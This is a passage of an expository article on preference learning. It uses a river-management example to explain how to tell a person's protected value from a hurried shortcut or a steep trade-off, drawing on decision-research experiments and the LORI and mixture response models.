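# Telling protected values from shortcuts by asking preference questions under easier conditions

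## Strict priorities, shortcuts and steep trade-offs

In preference learning, a computer system uses a person's choices, usually between two options at a time, to estimate what they want. The estimate then guides what the system does or recommends on their behalf. The choices are especially hard to interpret when the person puts the same consideration first every time. They may be acting on a conviction, they may be answering in haste, or they may never have been offered enough to compromise on that consideration.

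Suppose a town is deciding how to manage its river, and a planning assistant (a program that gathers residents' preferences) asks one resident a series of questions. Each question is a choice between a plan that keeps a species of fish in the river and one that loses the species but saves each household $200 a year. The resident has ten seconds per question and chooses to keep the fish every time.

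The resident may hold a strict priority, putting fish before any amount of money. This is explanation L, for lexicographic. Under explanation S, for shortcut, the resident is hurrying. They look for the line about fish, choose the plan that keeps the species and never consider the money, although with time to think they would give up a species for anything above $300 per household per year. Under explanation C, for compensatory, the resident weighs the money every time, hurried or not, but wants more than $800 to give up a species, so $200 is too little.

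More questions of the same kind will not help, because all three explanations predict the same answer. Leaving aside slips and changes of mind, this is what each one predicts when the price or the clock changes:

| Explanation | $200, ten seconds | $900, ten seconds | $200, no limit | $500, no limit | $900, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: strict priority | fish | fish | fish | fish | fish |
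| S: shortcut hiding $300 | fish | fish | fish | money | money |
| C: steep trade-off at $800 | fish | money | fish | fish | money |

Raising the price without removing the time limit doesn't distinguish L from S. Removing the time limit while keeping the price at $200 doesn't distinguish any of the three. An unhurried question at $500 identifies S, and an unhurried question at $900 then distinguishes C from L. Under S, the hurried answer at $200 was correct by the resident's own standards, since $200 is less than $300, but the assistant would be wrong to apply that answer at $500.

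### Priorities, rates and shortcuts

A strict (lexicographic) priority orders options the way a dictionary orders words. The first consideration decides, and lower ones count only when the options tie on it. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) point out that such an ordering is awkward when options differ only slightly on the first consideration. If one plan gives the fish a 99% chance of survival and another gives them 98.9% but saves every household $5,000, a resident whose first priority is the chance of survival must turn down the $5,000. Partly for this reason, they note, people often treat the lexicographic rule as a rough guide to deciding rather than an exact description of anyone's preferences.

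Having a strict priority also differs from caring about only one thing. If two plans both keep the fish and one is cheaper, a resident with a strict priority for the fish takes the cheaper plan, while someone who cares only about fish has no reason to choose between them. In machine learning, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that a single reward function, which gives each option one overall score, is often inadequate for a person with ranked priorities.

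In a compensatory trade-off, enough of one good makes up for a loss of another. The trade-off rate is how much of one good the person requires to give up one unit of the other. In the example, it is $300 per species under S and $800 under C. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) states the condition more generally: some change in one value can make up for a sufficiently small change in the other. A trade-off is steep when its rate is higher than any amount the questions offer. Steepness therefore depends partly on the questionnaire, since C looks like a strict priority if the questions offer at most $200 per species, but like an ordinary trade-off if they offer $900.

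A shortcut is a rule that ignores some information to save effort. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define a heuristic in much the same way, and add that the process may be conscious or unconscious. They also question the older assumption that saving effort must mean deciding worse, and argue that how well a heuristic does has to be tested by experiment. Deciding on one feature alone is a shortcut, and haste seems to encourage such rules. Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, report five studies consistent with their hypothesis that time pressure makes people rely more on noncompensatory rules, under which a strength on one feature cannot offset a weakness on another.

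S assumes that the resident has a rate of $300 whether or not they consult it, and not all psychologists would accept that. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people often have no well-defined preference in advance and construct one on the spot, using a strategy that depends on the demands of the task. If so, $300 is the rate this resident would construct on one unhurried occasion, and they might construct a different rate on another. Baron accepts that people construct their responses, often by guessing at facts they lack, but thinks there is still something to measure, at least in an ideal world with plenty of time for measuring. The assistant can rely on a weaker claim than Baron's, because it needs S to predict only that the resident, given time, would accept some offers they refuse in a hurry.

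### Protected values

A protected value is one that its holder says nobody should give up for any benefit, however large. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe this in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution between one good and the other. The definition concerns what people say and endorse, so they may still breach the value in practice and regret it.

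Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values come from deontological rules, which require or forbid an act whatever its consequences. Baron's example is "Do not destroy natural processes irreversibly." This rule forbids wiping out a species but doesn't require anyone to prevent a natural extinction.

Several typical properties of protected values follow from the proposal. People who hold them are typically insensitive to quantity, because if the act itself is wrong, destroying one species is as bad as destroying a hundred. They are also concerned with their own part in the act. A person may refuse to buy shares in a company that violates the value even when another buyer will take them at the same price, so that refusing changes nothing. Holders also tend to see the rule as a moral obligation that binds everyone, to feel anger at the thought of breaking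 it, and to deny that keeping it requires giving anything up. In the five experiments of *Protected Values*, each of these properties was associated with refusing trade-offs.

The marks are only a rough guide to diagnosis, because they are more common among people with protected values but also appear in many people without them. Lim and Baron asked 230 people, nearly all of them students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, about 20 actions chosen as likely to provoke absolute opposition. For each action, respondents could say that they did not oppose it, that the benefits would have to be great enough, or that nobody should allow it under any circumstances. The last answer, which counted as a protected value, made up 54.5% of responses. Among absolute opponents, 36% said the action was worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50% of those who would allow it for great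 enough benefits. Absolute opponents were also more likely to say it was wrong to own any investment in a company or government that did the thing (84%, compared with 51%).

Those differences are real, but they are weak evidence about any one person. On these averages, learning that an opponent ignores quantity multiplies the odds that their value is protected by about 1.3 (64% against 50%), and learning that they object to the investment multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

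The quantity mark can even reverse with the question format. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates three scenarios. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Half the participants named the largest number of downstream extinctions they would accept to open the dam. In this group, people with protected values named lower numbers than the rest, as the theory predicts. The other half answered yes or no at a series of levels (2 species, 6, 10, 14, 18), and people with protected values accepted higher losses than the rest. Bartels and Medin suspect that the first format draws attention to whether to act at all, and the second to the balance of fish saved and lost.

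The dam also shows that a protected value can differ from a strict priority. A strict priority on the number of surviving species requires opening the dam, since that saves 20 species and destroys 2. Someone with a rule against causing extinctions may leave it shut and lose the 20. In the resident's questions, the rule and the priority lead to the same choices only because every plan that saves money also destroys the species. If the cheaper plan merely stopped paying for a hatchery, a rule about acts might permit it, while L as defined above would still rule it out. It is also unsettled whether the rules are mostly prohibitions. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental scenarios and found that protected values were more often associated with a felt duty to act than with a ban on acting.

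An assistant can expect some absolute answers about rivers. When Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students, 36% said that no benefit could justify building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction, though some people back away from such answers when pressed for counterexamples.

### Choosing the question and the conditions

Active preference learning means choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. The learner starts with a set of possibilities, here L, S and C, and a probability for each. It uses a response model, which is a formula for how likely each answer is under each possibility, to calculate how much a candidate question would reduce its uncertainty on average. This is the question's expected information gain. The learner asks the question with the largest gain, updates the probabilities and repeats. Another $200 question under the ten-second limit has a gain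 of zero, since the answer is the fish under all three possibilities. The method suits settings where answers are scarce. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies it to clinicians' priorities, with a fixed budget of comparisons to respect their time. However, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that response models typically assume people choose purely by which option is better by their own values, and don't explicitly account for what people noticed. A learner with such a model cannot represent S, so it would treat the hurried answers as evidence of people's values and infer that they put a very high price on fish.

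To find S, the assistant has to vary both the question and the conditions under which it asks. It can create relaxed conditions by giving the person ample time, free and clear information, a manageable but adequate set of options, and help comparing them.

Even with enough time, a resident in the river case may lack facts. Baron imagines being asked to value the rescue of ten sea otters from an oil spill, and realizes he doesn't know how they would die or whether that would be worse than their usual death, perhaps being eaten by sharks. Similarly, a resident may not know whether the fish live in other rivers, and "keep the fish" may be a sensible guess until they find out.

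People may also refuse a trade-off because of the other options available. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people who reject a trade-off when they can avoid doing harm altogether become much more willing to accept it when every option does some harm. A resident choosing between a harmless plan and a harmful one can easily avoid doing harm, so picking the harmless plan reveals little about their trade-off rates.

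Comparing options also takes effort. Baron calls it "almost painful" to say how much one would pay in car-inspection costs to prevent ten deaths a year in Philadelphia. Some pairs of options may be hard to compare however they are worded. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) base their response model on the assumption that answers become unreliable when two options are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. Helping people compare options also carries a risk. In a 12-person study by Merker and colleagues, some questions came with a note naming the feature that a simulated robot was unsure about. The notes made the questions easier to answer and improved what the robot learned, but some participants felt confined to a single feature when they wanted to balance several. Similarly, a note telling the resident to concentrate on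 the fish could produce the pattern the assistant is trying to explain.

### What a wrong model costs

Suppose S is true and the assistant records L. A plan would lose the species but save each household $500 a year. The resident would have accepted the loss for $300 a year, so the plan would leave them $200 a year better off, but the assistant rules it out. They may never find out, because the assistant treats the matter as closed and has no reason to show them the plan.

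Now suppose the assistant records a rate of $300 and accepts the same plan. If C is true, it has accepted $500 a year for something the resident valued at $800, a loss of $300 a year. If L is true, it has sold something the resident would not sell, and no rebate on the household bill makes up for that. The river has also lost a species, and correcting the model later will not bring it back. On these numbers, recording a false rate is the worse mistake, though a town that turns down good plans year after year is also worse off.

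Recording a resident's values wrongly has different consequences when the assistant combines many residents' values. Baron and Leshner describe how one infinite value makes the average infinite, whatever the other values are. If a hundred residents would all accept $300 but the assistant wrongly records one of them as L, no saving is ever large enough. If another resident has an equally absolute claim on the other side, averaging cannot decide between them. A referendum avoids the problem because only the median counts, but it ignores how much each person cares. The opposite error is easier to miss. If the hundredth resident does hold a strict priority and the assistant records a rate of $800, the average is $305, and a plan that saves $310 goes ahead even though no sum of money could have met that resident's objection.

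## Writing each explanation as a model of answers

A resident who would give up a species for $800 probably won't switch answers at exactly $800. Near that price they may hesitate, misread a figure, or answer differently from one day to the next. The response models for L, S and C allow for this by giving each answer a probability.

In the formulas, plan A keeps the fish, plan B loses them, and s is what plan B saves each household per year, in hundreds of dollars. P(A) is the probability that the resident chooses plan A, and exp(z) is e raised to the power z.

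### C: a weighted trade-off

The standard model of a compensatory trade-off is the logistic choice rule. It multiplies each feature of a plan by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)))

Here d₁ is how many more species plan A keeps than plan B, d₂ is how much more money it saves, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights on species and money. α, which is never negative, measures how consistently the resident picks the plan with the higher score. When α is 0, the resident is equally likely to pick either plan, and when α is very large, the resident almost always picks the one with the higher score.

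In the river questions d₁ is 1 and d₂ is −s. Setting w₂ to 1 makes a hundred dollars the unit of value, so w₁ is the trade-off rate. Under C the rate is $800, which gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(8 − s)))

If α is 2, the resident keeps the fish 99.8% of the time at $500, half the time at $800 and 2% of the time at $1,000.

### L: a strict priority with a tolerance

For L, Hüyük and colleagues supply a formula that takes considerations one at a time. Each has a tolerance, ε, and a difference smaller than the tolerance will usually count as a tie. Let d₁ now be the difference in the fish's chance of survival, in percentage points. The formula first calculates how likely the resident is to see plan A as clearly better for the fish, clearly worse, or tied:

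better₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α₁(d₁ − ε₁)))

worse₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α₁(−d₁ − ε₁)))

tied₁ = 1 − better₁ − worse₁

The subscript 1 marks the first consideration, and α₁ measures consistency on it. Money is the second consideration, with its own α₂ and ε₂, and it matters only after a tie:

P(A) = better₁ + tied₁ × better₂

If the plans tie on money too, some probability is left over, and in their simulations Hüyük and colleagues split it at random.

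Suppose ε₁ is 1 point and α₁ is 5. If one plan is certain to keep the fish and the other is certain to lose them, d₁ is 100, better₁ is almost 1, and no saving makes any difference. If the plans give the fish a 99% and a 98.9% chance, tied₁ is 98.5%, so the resident nearly always decides by money and takes the $5,000. Without the tolerance, a strict priority would require the resident to refuse the money over a difference of only 0.1 points.

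A tolerance also allows preferences to run in a circle. For example, three plans might give the fish a 98%, 98.6% and 99.2% chance and save $400, $200 and nothing, respectively. With a tolerance of 1 point, the resident prefers the first plan to the second and the second to the third, because each pair counts as tied on fish and the earlier plan saves more. But they prefer the third to the first, because the 1.2-point difference exceeds the tolerance. A model that gives each plan a single score cannot produce such a circle. The idea of a tolerance goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who reported circular choices between gambles in 1969. Goswami and colleagues note that later experiments do not conclusively support his finding. Even a clear circle would be evidence of a tolerance and not of a refusal to trade, since someone who ignores small differences but weighs large ones can also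 have circular preferences.

### Learning an ordering from comparisons

Hüyük and colleagues also showed how to learn the considerations and their order from choices. Their method, LORI, starts with a record of how often a person or group preferred one option over another. The analyst chooses the number of reward functions (two in both healthcare examples) and gives each one adjustable weights on the options' features.

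The program starts with arbitrary weights and uses the formula for L to calculate the probability of every recorded answer. It multiplies these probabilities together to get the likelihood, which is how probable the whole record would be if the weights were right. It then adjusts the weights and tolerances slightly in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest, and repeats this until the likelihood stops rising. Nobody has to specify which consideration comes first, because if the fish matter most, the likelihood is highest when the first function puts its weight on fish.

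LORI is an early method of this kind. Previous methods could learn the order of a given list of features, but Hüyük and colleagues believed LORI was the first to learn ordered reward functions in general from preferences alone.

They tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated expert wanted a smaller tumor only once the patient's average white blood cell count reached a safe level. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4% of new ones correctly, while a method that learned a single reward function from the same comparisons predicted 89.1%. When the simulated expert used a single weighted score instead, the two methods did about equally well (96.9% and 97.0%). LORI can therefore predict well even when the expert has no strict priority, so high accuracy alone is not evidence of one.

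They then applied LORI to US liver transplant records, using about 2.5 million comparisons between patients based on need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life the transplant would add). The single reward function traded one day of need for about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. LORI put need first, and when two patients' need differed by more than about 65 days, practically no benefit could make up for the difference. LORI's first reward function still gave benefit a tiny weight, trading one day of need for on the order of a hundred days of benefit.

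The result fits the way the US allocates livers. The system offers each organ according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may turn it down to wait for one that would help their patient more. So the ordering may come from this procedure rather than from any clinician's refusal to trade need for benefit. LORI cannot distinguish these two explanations, because its formula has no term for the procedure, the time available or the effort of comparing patients. Given only the river resident's hurried answers, it would fit L and S equally well.

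In one simulation, Hüyük and colleagues had the top priority change between controlling the tumor and limiting side effects at age 40, and LORI estimated the age at which it changed. As a possible remedy, an assistant could record the time limit instead of age and check whether the resident puts the fish first only when hurried. Their experiments did not test this use.

### S: a shortcut that depends on the cost of deciding

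Under S, the resident sometimes looks only at the fish and sometimes weighs fish against money. A mixture model averages the two ways of deciding:

P(A) = λ(c) + (1 − λ(c)) / (1 + exp(−α(3 − s)))

λ(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bc)))

The difficulty of deciding, c, combines time pressure, missing information and mental effort. λ(c) is the chance that the resident uses the one-feature rule, which always keeps the fish. Otherwise they use the logistic rule with a rate of $300, hence the 3. a sets how often they use the one-feature rule when c is 0, and b, which is positive, sets how quickly that chance rises with c. If c is 1 under the ten-second limit and 0 under relaxed conditions, then setting a to −3 and b to 6 gives the one-feature rule a 95% chance under the limit and 5% under relaxed conditions. These values are only illustrative, but experiments support the assumption that people use such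 rules less when deciding is easier.

The closest precedent tested on people's answers comes from survey economics. In *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, Swait and Adamowicz (1997) analyzed surveys in which people made a series of hypothetical choices. They assumed that each respondent was in one of several hidden states at each question, each with its own weights, and that the chance of each state depended on the question's complexity and how much work the respondent had already done. They concluded that people moved toward a simpler rule as the questions became more complex. Every state in their model is still a weighted sum, so a rule that looks only at brand, for instance, is a sum in which every other feature has a weight of zero. In the journal version, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, Swait and Adamowicz (2001) say explicitly that they keep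 a compensatory framework throughout.

They measured complexity by entropy, which for two options is highest when the person is equally likely to choose either and zero when the person is certain to choose one. By that measure, a question near the resident's own rate is the most complex. A resident with a rate of $300 may therefore fall back on the fish at $320 even with no time limit, so c should depend on the question as well as the time allowed.

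Haste might also just make people careless, which would lower α and leave λ unchanged. A careless resident with a rate of $300 would choose more randomly, so at $1,000 they would keep the fish at most half the time, whereas a resident using the shortcut would keep them about 95% of the time.

### Editing features before combining them

A shortcut can also simplify a feature without ignoring it. For example, a resident might treat any saving under $250 as nothing. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model this in two stages. First, an editing rule for each feature turns its value into points. Then a fixed rule adds up the points and compares the options:

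P(A) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two options' values on feature i, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature. Σ sums over all the features, and σ is an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic curve, that turns the total into a probability. If every editing rule just multiplies by a weight, the formula is the logistic rule again. The resident who ignores small savings has an editing rule for money that stays at zero up to $250. The editing rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

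Cousins and colleagues tested the model on answers from 55 people in two earlier studies. Each person had spent ten days making 60 choices a day about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the first study, the descriptions gave each patient's number of dependents, the extra years of life expected from a transplant, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers, using 70% for training and the rest for testing.

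Average accuracy was 90% in both studies, hardly better than ordinary logistic models, which averaged 90% and 89%. On five simulated decision-makers programmed with shortcuts that people had described in interviews, average accuracy was 89%, compared with 85% for the logistic models.

The main gain was a more detailed account of how each person seemed to decide. In one participant's model, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. Extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents, and crimes hardly counted. The logistic model showed only that dependents and drinks mattered most and that crimes mattered little. Cousins and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people would recognize these rules as their own.

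One of the simulated decision-makers had a strict priority. It chose the patient who had dependents, broke ties by who would gain more years of life, and broke any remaining ties by who had waited longer. The two-stage model predicted its choices better than a logistic model or a small neural network did. But the two-stage model adds up points, so it can represent a strict priority only by giving the first feature a very large number of points.

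It also cannot represent S as it stands. Cousins and colleagues say their assumptions describe how a person would decide without internal or external constraints, yet people's actual answers may reflect haste or fatigue. In their tests, the editing rules could depend on facts about the patients but not on how much time the participant had. A version for the river would have to give money zero points when the resident is hurried and its normal points otherwise.

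### What the models predict

With α at 2 and the other values as above, the three models give these probabilities of keeping the fish.

| Explanation | Hurried, $200 | Hurried, $500 | Hurried, $1,000 | Relaxed, $200 | Relaxed, $500 | Relaxed, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: strict priority | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) |
| S: shortcut hiding $300 | fish (99%) | fish (95%) | fish (95%) | fish (89%) | money (6%) | money (5%) |
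| C: steep trade-off at $800 | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) | money (2%) | fish (>99%) | fish (>99%) | money (2%) |

If the resident keeps the fish at $1,000 under relaxed conditions, that answer favors L over S by about 20 to 1 and L over C by more than 50 to 1. If they take the money, that answer is strong evidence against L but barely distinguishes S from C. As written, L gives taking the money a probability near zero, so a single mistaken click would practically rule L out. A working version should include in every model a small chance of a mistaken answer, perhaps 2%.

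### How a steep trade-off passes for a strict priority

The table includes only one version of C. A version with a rate of $5,000, which is more than any saving on offer, would match L in every column.

A weighted sum can produce exactly the same choices as a strict priority. Suppose each plan either does or doesn't keep the fish, keep a footpath open and lower household bills, and that these features have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A plan that only keeps the fish scores 4, and a plan that does both of the other things but loses the fish scores 3, so a plan that keeps the fish always beats one that doesn't. If two plans tie on fish, the one that keeps the footpath open scores higher, and if they tie on that too, the one that lowers bills does. The eight possible plans score from 0 to 7, in the same order that a strict priority would put them, so none of the 28 pairs of different plans can distinguish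 the two models.

But the weighted sum is still compensatory. With two more benefits worth 1 point each, a plan that has everything except the fish scores 5, which is enough to outweigh the fish. The imitation was perfect only because the original questions never included enough other benefits to do this.

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, prove exactly when a weighted sum reproduces a strict priority order over features with a limited number of levels. The smallest step on each feature must add more to the score than the largest change in all lower-priority features combined. Clock times written in hours, minutes and seconds meet this condition. The time with more hours is always later, even though an hour is worth only 3,600 seconds, because the minutes and seconds never add up to a full hour.

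The same reasoning covers any finite set of river questions. Let M be the largest saving offered and δ the smallest nonzero difference in the fish's chance of survival. If a strict priority without a tolerance fits all the answers, so does any trade-off rate above M/δ. Refusing $1,000 to save a species outright is consistent with any rate above $1,000. Refusing $1,000 for a 1-point improvement in its chance of survival implies a rate above $100,000, if the resident values chances in proportion. More questions can raise this minimum rate but never make it infinite. Asking about smaller differences also stops helping once they fall below the tolerance, because even a resident with a strict priority would then take the money.

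The two models differ in principle. As Kohli and Jedidi note, economists have known since at least 1954 that no single score can represent a strict priority over two features that vary continuously. But showing this difference takes infinitely many comparisons, and the assistant will have only a limited number.

This affects how to read studies that count people with strict priorities. Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 business students to rate 16 laptops. Because a weighted sum can always imitate a lexicographic rule, which applies strict priorities, they classified a student as using some kind of lexicographic rule unless the weighted sum fitted significantly better. They classified 46 students this way, only 14 of them as using the standard version. Prices ran from $1,999 to $2,895, so the 46 could include a student who would have given up a favorite brand for a $1,500 discount.

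A recent automated study ended with a similar ambiguity. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which language models propose theories of how people decide, design experiments to tell the theories apart and revise the weaker one. In ten online experiments, 250 people chose between products using ratings from experts whose reliability differed, and AutoCog finished with two theories.

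One theory is a weighted sum in which each expert's weight is their reliability raised to some power. For experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, a power of 1 lets the second and third together outvote the first (1.3 to 0.9). With a power of 3, the first outvotes both (0.73 to 0.56), as under a strict priority. The other theory is a mixture, in which people sometimes follow the most reliable expert who favors one product and sometimes weigh all the ratings. Unlike S, it treats each person's chance of using the shortcut as fixed, so it does not predict that people will weigh more of the ratings when deciding becomes easier.

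## Easing time, information and mental effort

The usual reason for expecting people to drop shortcuts when deciding gets easier is that they weigh effort against accuracy. A person has several ways of deciding, each with a cost in time and concentration, and picks the one with the best expected result after subtracting that cost. As a formula, the person picks the way of deciding, h, that maximizes

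E[V(h) − k × n(h)]

V(h) is the value of the option that method h leads to, n(h) is the number of facts it uses, and k is the effort of using one fact. E is the average over the questions the person expects to face. When k falls, methods that use many facts gain the most, so shortcuts should become less common.

Take the resident under S, who would give up the species for anything above $300. Before reading the figure, they think plan B is equally likely to save $100, $200 or $450. The average is $250, so a resident who doesn't look should keep the fish. Looking changes the choice only if the saving turns out to be $450, which would leave them $150 better off. That happens a third of the time, so looking is worth $50 on average. The resident should look if reading and weighing the figure costs them less than $50 worth of effort, and a ten-second limit may push the cost above that. (If the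 answer has little chance of affecting the town's decision, looking is worth much less.)

A resident with a strict priority gains nothing by looking at the money when the plans differ on fish. Neither does a resident under C who expects ordinary savings, since those are all well below $800. After 20 questions offering about $200, this resident may stop reading the figure and miss an offer of $900. Their answer would then look like L even though the assistant had asked the right question.

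### Which shortcuts pay, and when

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of formula to derive good shortcuts instead of starting from a list of known ones. In the task, a person chooses one of six gambles, whose payoffs depend on which of four outcomes occurs. The person can see how likely each outcome is but has to click to reveal any of the 24 payoffs, and in most versions each click deducts points.

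Their program breaks a decision into a series of smaller ones. After each click, it either reveals another payoff or stops and takes the gamble with the highest expected value, using the average for any payoff it has not revealed. It chooses between these by estimating how much another payoff would improve the final choice and comparing that with the fee.

When clicks are free, the program usually reveals nearly everything and calculates each gamble's expected payoff, which is a compensatory method. When one outcome is much more likely than the rest, it more often compares all six gambles on that outcome alone. Psychologists call this rule take-the-best, and it resembles reading only the line about fish. As clicks cost more, the program shifts to a rule that needs even fewer of them. It goes through the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops at the first one that is high enough. It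 also has an intermediate rule, which starts with the most likely outcome and then checks the second most likely for the most promising gambles.

Krueger and colleagues tested these predictions on 2,368 people recruited online. Each person made 20 choices in one of 50 versions of the task, with a fee of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points per click. As predicted, people moved toward the rule that needed the fewest clicks as the fee rose from 1 to 8. But the first increase, from 0 to 1 point, had the largest effect on how much they looked at. It reduced the number of payoffs revealed by one standard deviation, compared with about 0.3 for each later increase. This is a reason for the assistant to show the facts without requiring even one extra click.

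Free information did not eliminate shortcuts, however. People rarely revealed every payoff unless clicks were free, and even then they used the intermediate rule more than the program did. Across all versions, they revealed 3.8 fewer payoffs per choice than the program. Krueger and colleagues had to charge the program an extra 2.1 points per click to make it reveal as few as people did. This extra charge may reflect the effort of clicking and thinking, which better conditions could reduce further. Or people may look at less information than would benefit them, in which case making it easier to get will not help much.

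### Removing the deadline

A deadline, unlike a fee, can cut off a careful method before it finishes. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten ways of deciding and counted the elementary steps in each, such as reading a number or comparing two. They scored accuracy from 0 for a random choice to 1 for the choice a full weighted sum would make. With a cap of 50 steps, the weighted sum's accuracy fell as low as 0.2 in one set of problems. The accuracy of a rule that went through the features in order of importance and discarded options below a cutoff fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average. So a person under a tight deadline may be right to use a shortcut, even by their own standards.

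Sixteen undergraduates then made 40 choices, each among four gambles. Half the choices had no time limit and half had a 15-second limit. The figures were in closed boxes that opened when the student moved the cursor over them, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long.

| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Total time looking | 25.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
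| Time per box | 0.67 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% |

The students clearly hurried and skipped some information, but the evidence that they changed their method is weaker. Their method was scored from −1 (always comparing the options on one feature at a time) to +1 (always reading one option through before the next). The score moved only from −0.22 to −0.28, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their attention did become significantly more uneven across the outcomes. In a further experiment, ten students with a 25-second limit also hurried but showed no sign of changing method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then skip the less important facts, and change their method only if that is not enough.

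This makes the original river example look a little too easy. The illustration of S assumed that removing the deadline would cut the chance of a shortcut from 95% to 5%, but nothing in these experiments suggests such a large drop. Ten seconds may not even be a tight limit. By Payne and colleagues' count, a weighted sum takes about 28 steps for two options with two features, and about 400 for eight options with eight features. Comparing two river plans described only by fish and money would therefore take about 28 steps, which a resident could finish even under the 50-step cap. Time pressure is a more plausible explanation for the resident's answers if each plan runs to many lines.

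Removing the deadline may also leave another kind of time pressure in place. *Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) reports three experiments in which people looked up facts on a computerized board and drew a conclusion from them. Some people had a fixed time for each choice, while others lost out if they were slow. A lexicographic rule predicted their conclusions best under high pressure of either kind, and a weighted sum did so under low pressure. A resident who earns a flat fee per questionnaire is under the second kind of pressure even without a deadline.

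Telling such a resident to be careful may not help. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, found that people generally adapted well when delay was costly, but not when features of the task required conflicting adjustments. When delay was costly, people whose goal was accuracy also had lower expected payoffs than those whose goal was to save effort.

*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) describes an experiment in which people sorted items into two classes using three features. At the fastest pace they relied mainly on the first feature, and at the medium and slow paces they gave more weight to the other two. This supports the direction of the effect that S assumes, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is for questions about values.

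### Showing the facts and doing the arithmetic

In many of these experiments, people had to open boxes one at a time, so using many facts took more effort. Results can be very different when everything is in view. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, describe an influential 2008 experiment by Glöckner and Betsch in which people drew conclusions from several clues shown together. Most used something like a weighted sum, and took about 1.5 seconds. In later work by Glöckner and Betsch, adding a clue that fitted with the others sometimes made people faster, which would be strange if they were reading the clues one by one.

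Atun and colleagues also describe an experiment by Brusovansky and others, in which people chose between two job candidates with numerical scores on three to five qualities. The experimenters told them how much each quality counted. People took less than two seconds on average and picked the better candidate about 85% of the time. For about 60% of them, a weighted average described their choices better than take-the-best did.

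If these findings carry over to values, the layout of a question may matter more than the time limit. A resident might easily weigh fish against money in ten seconds with both plans in full view, but not bother, even with unlimited time, if the comparison requires opening drop-down menus. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show which matters more.

The layout can also determine which shortcut is easy to use. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, recruited 206 people to predict which of two countries would have the higher economic output, using seven indicators. A colored check mark or cross showed which country was ahead on each indicator. The researchers told some participants to use take-the-best and others to count the marks in each country's favor. The indicators appeared in a new order each time, so people using take-the-best had to search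 for the most important one.

Counting used more of the information than take-the-best but was faster. With two seconds per question, people who counted did so about as well as before, while those using take-the-best followed their rule much less reliably. These results come from the 179 people who had learned their rule well enough and answered in time. In a second experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love changed the display so that the most important indicator was easy to find and the marks were hard to add up, and take-the-best then had the advantage.

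Participants had to use the rule they were given, so this result shows which rules a display makes easy to use, not which rules people would choose. Still, a questionnaire that always puts the fish at the top next to a picture makes the fish-only rule very easy to use. Changing the order of the lines between questions removes some of that advantage.

The assistant could also do some of the comparing. It could say that plan B saves $500 a year and loses one species, rather than listing two household budgets. If the effort account is right, this should encourage the resident to weigh the savings against the loss, because there is less work to do. None of the experiments described so far tested such an aid, so its benefit is a prediction.

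An aid for choosing between gambles can multiply payoffs by probabilities and pick the best one, but an aid for choosing between river plans has to stop before computing a total score. That score would require a trade-off rate between fish and money, which is what the assistant is trying to learn. If the assistant supplied the rate, the person's answer might only reflect the assistant's guess. The aid should also show how the plans differ on every feature, since Merker and colleagues' participants felt confined by notes that mentioned only one.

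### Response times and viewing times

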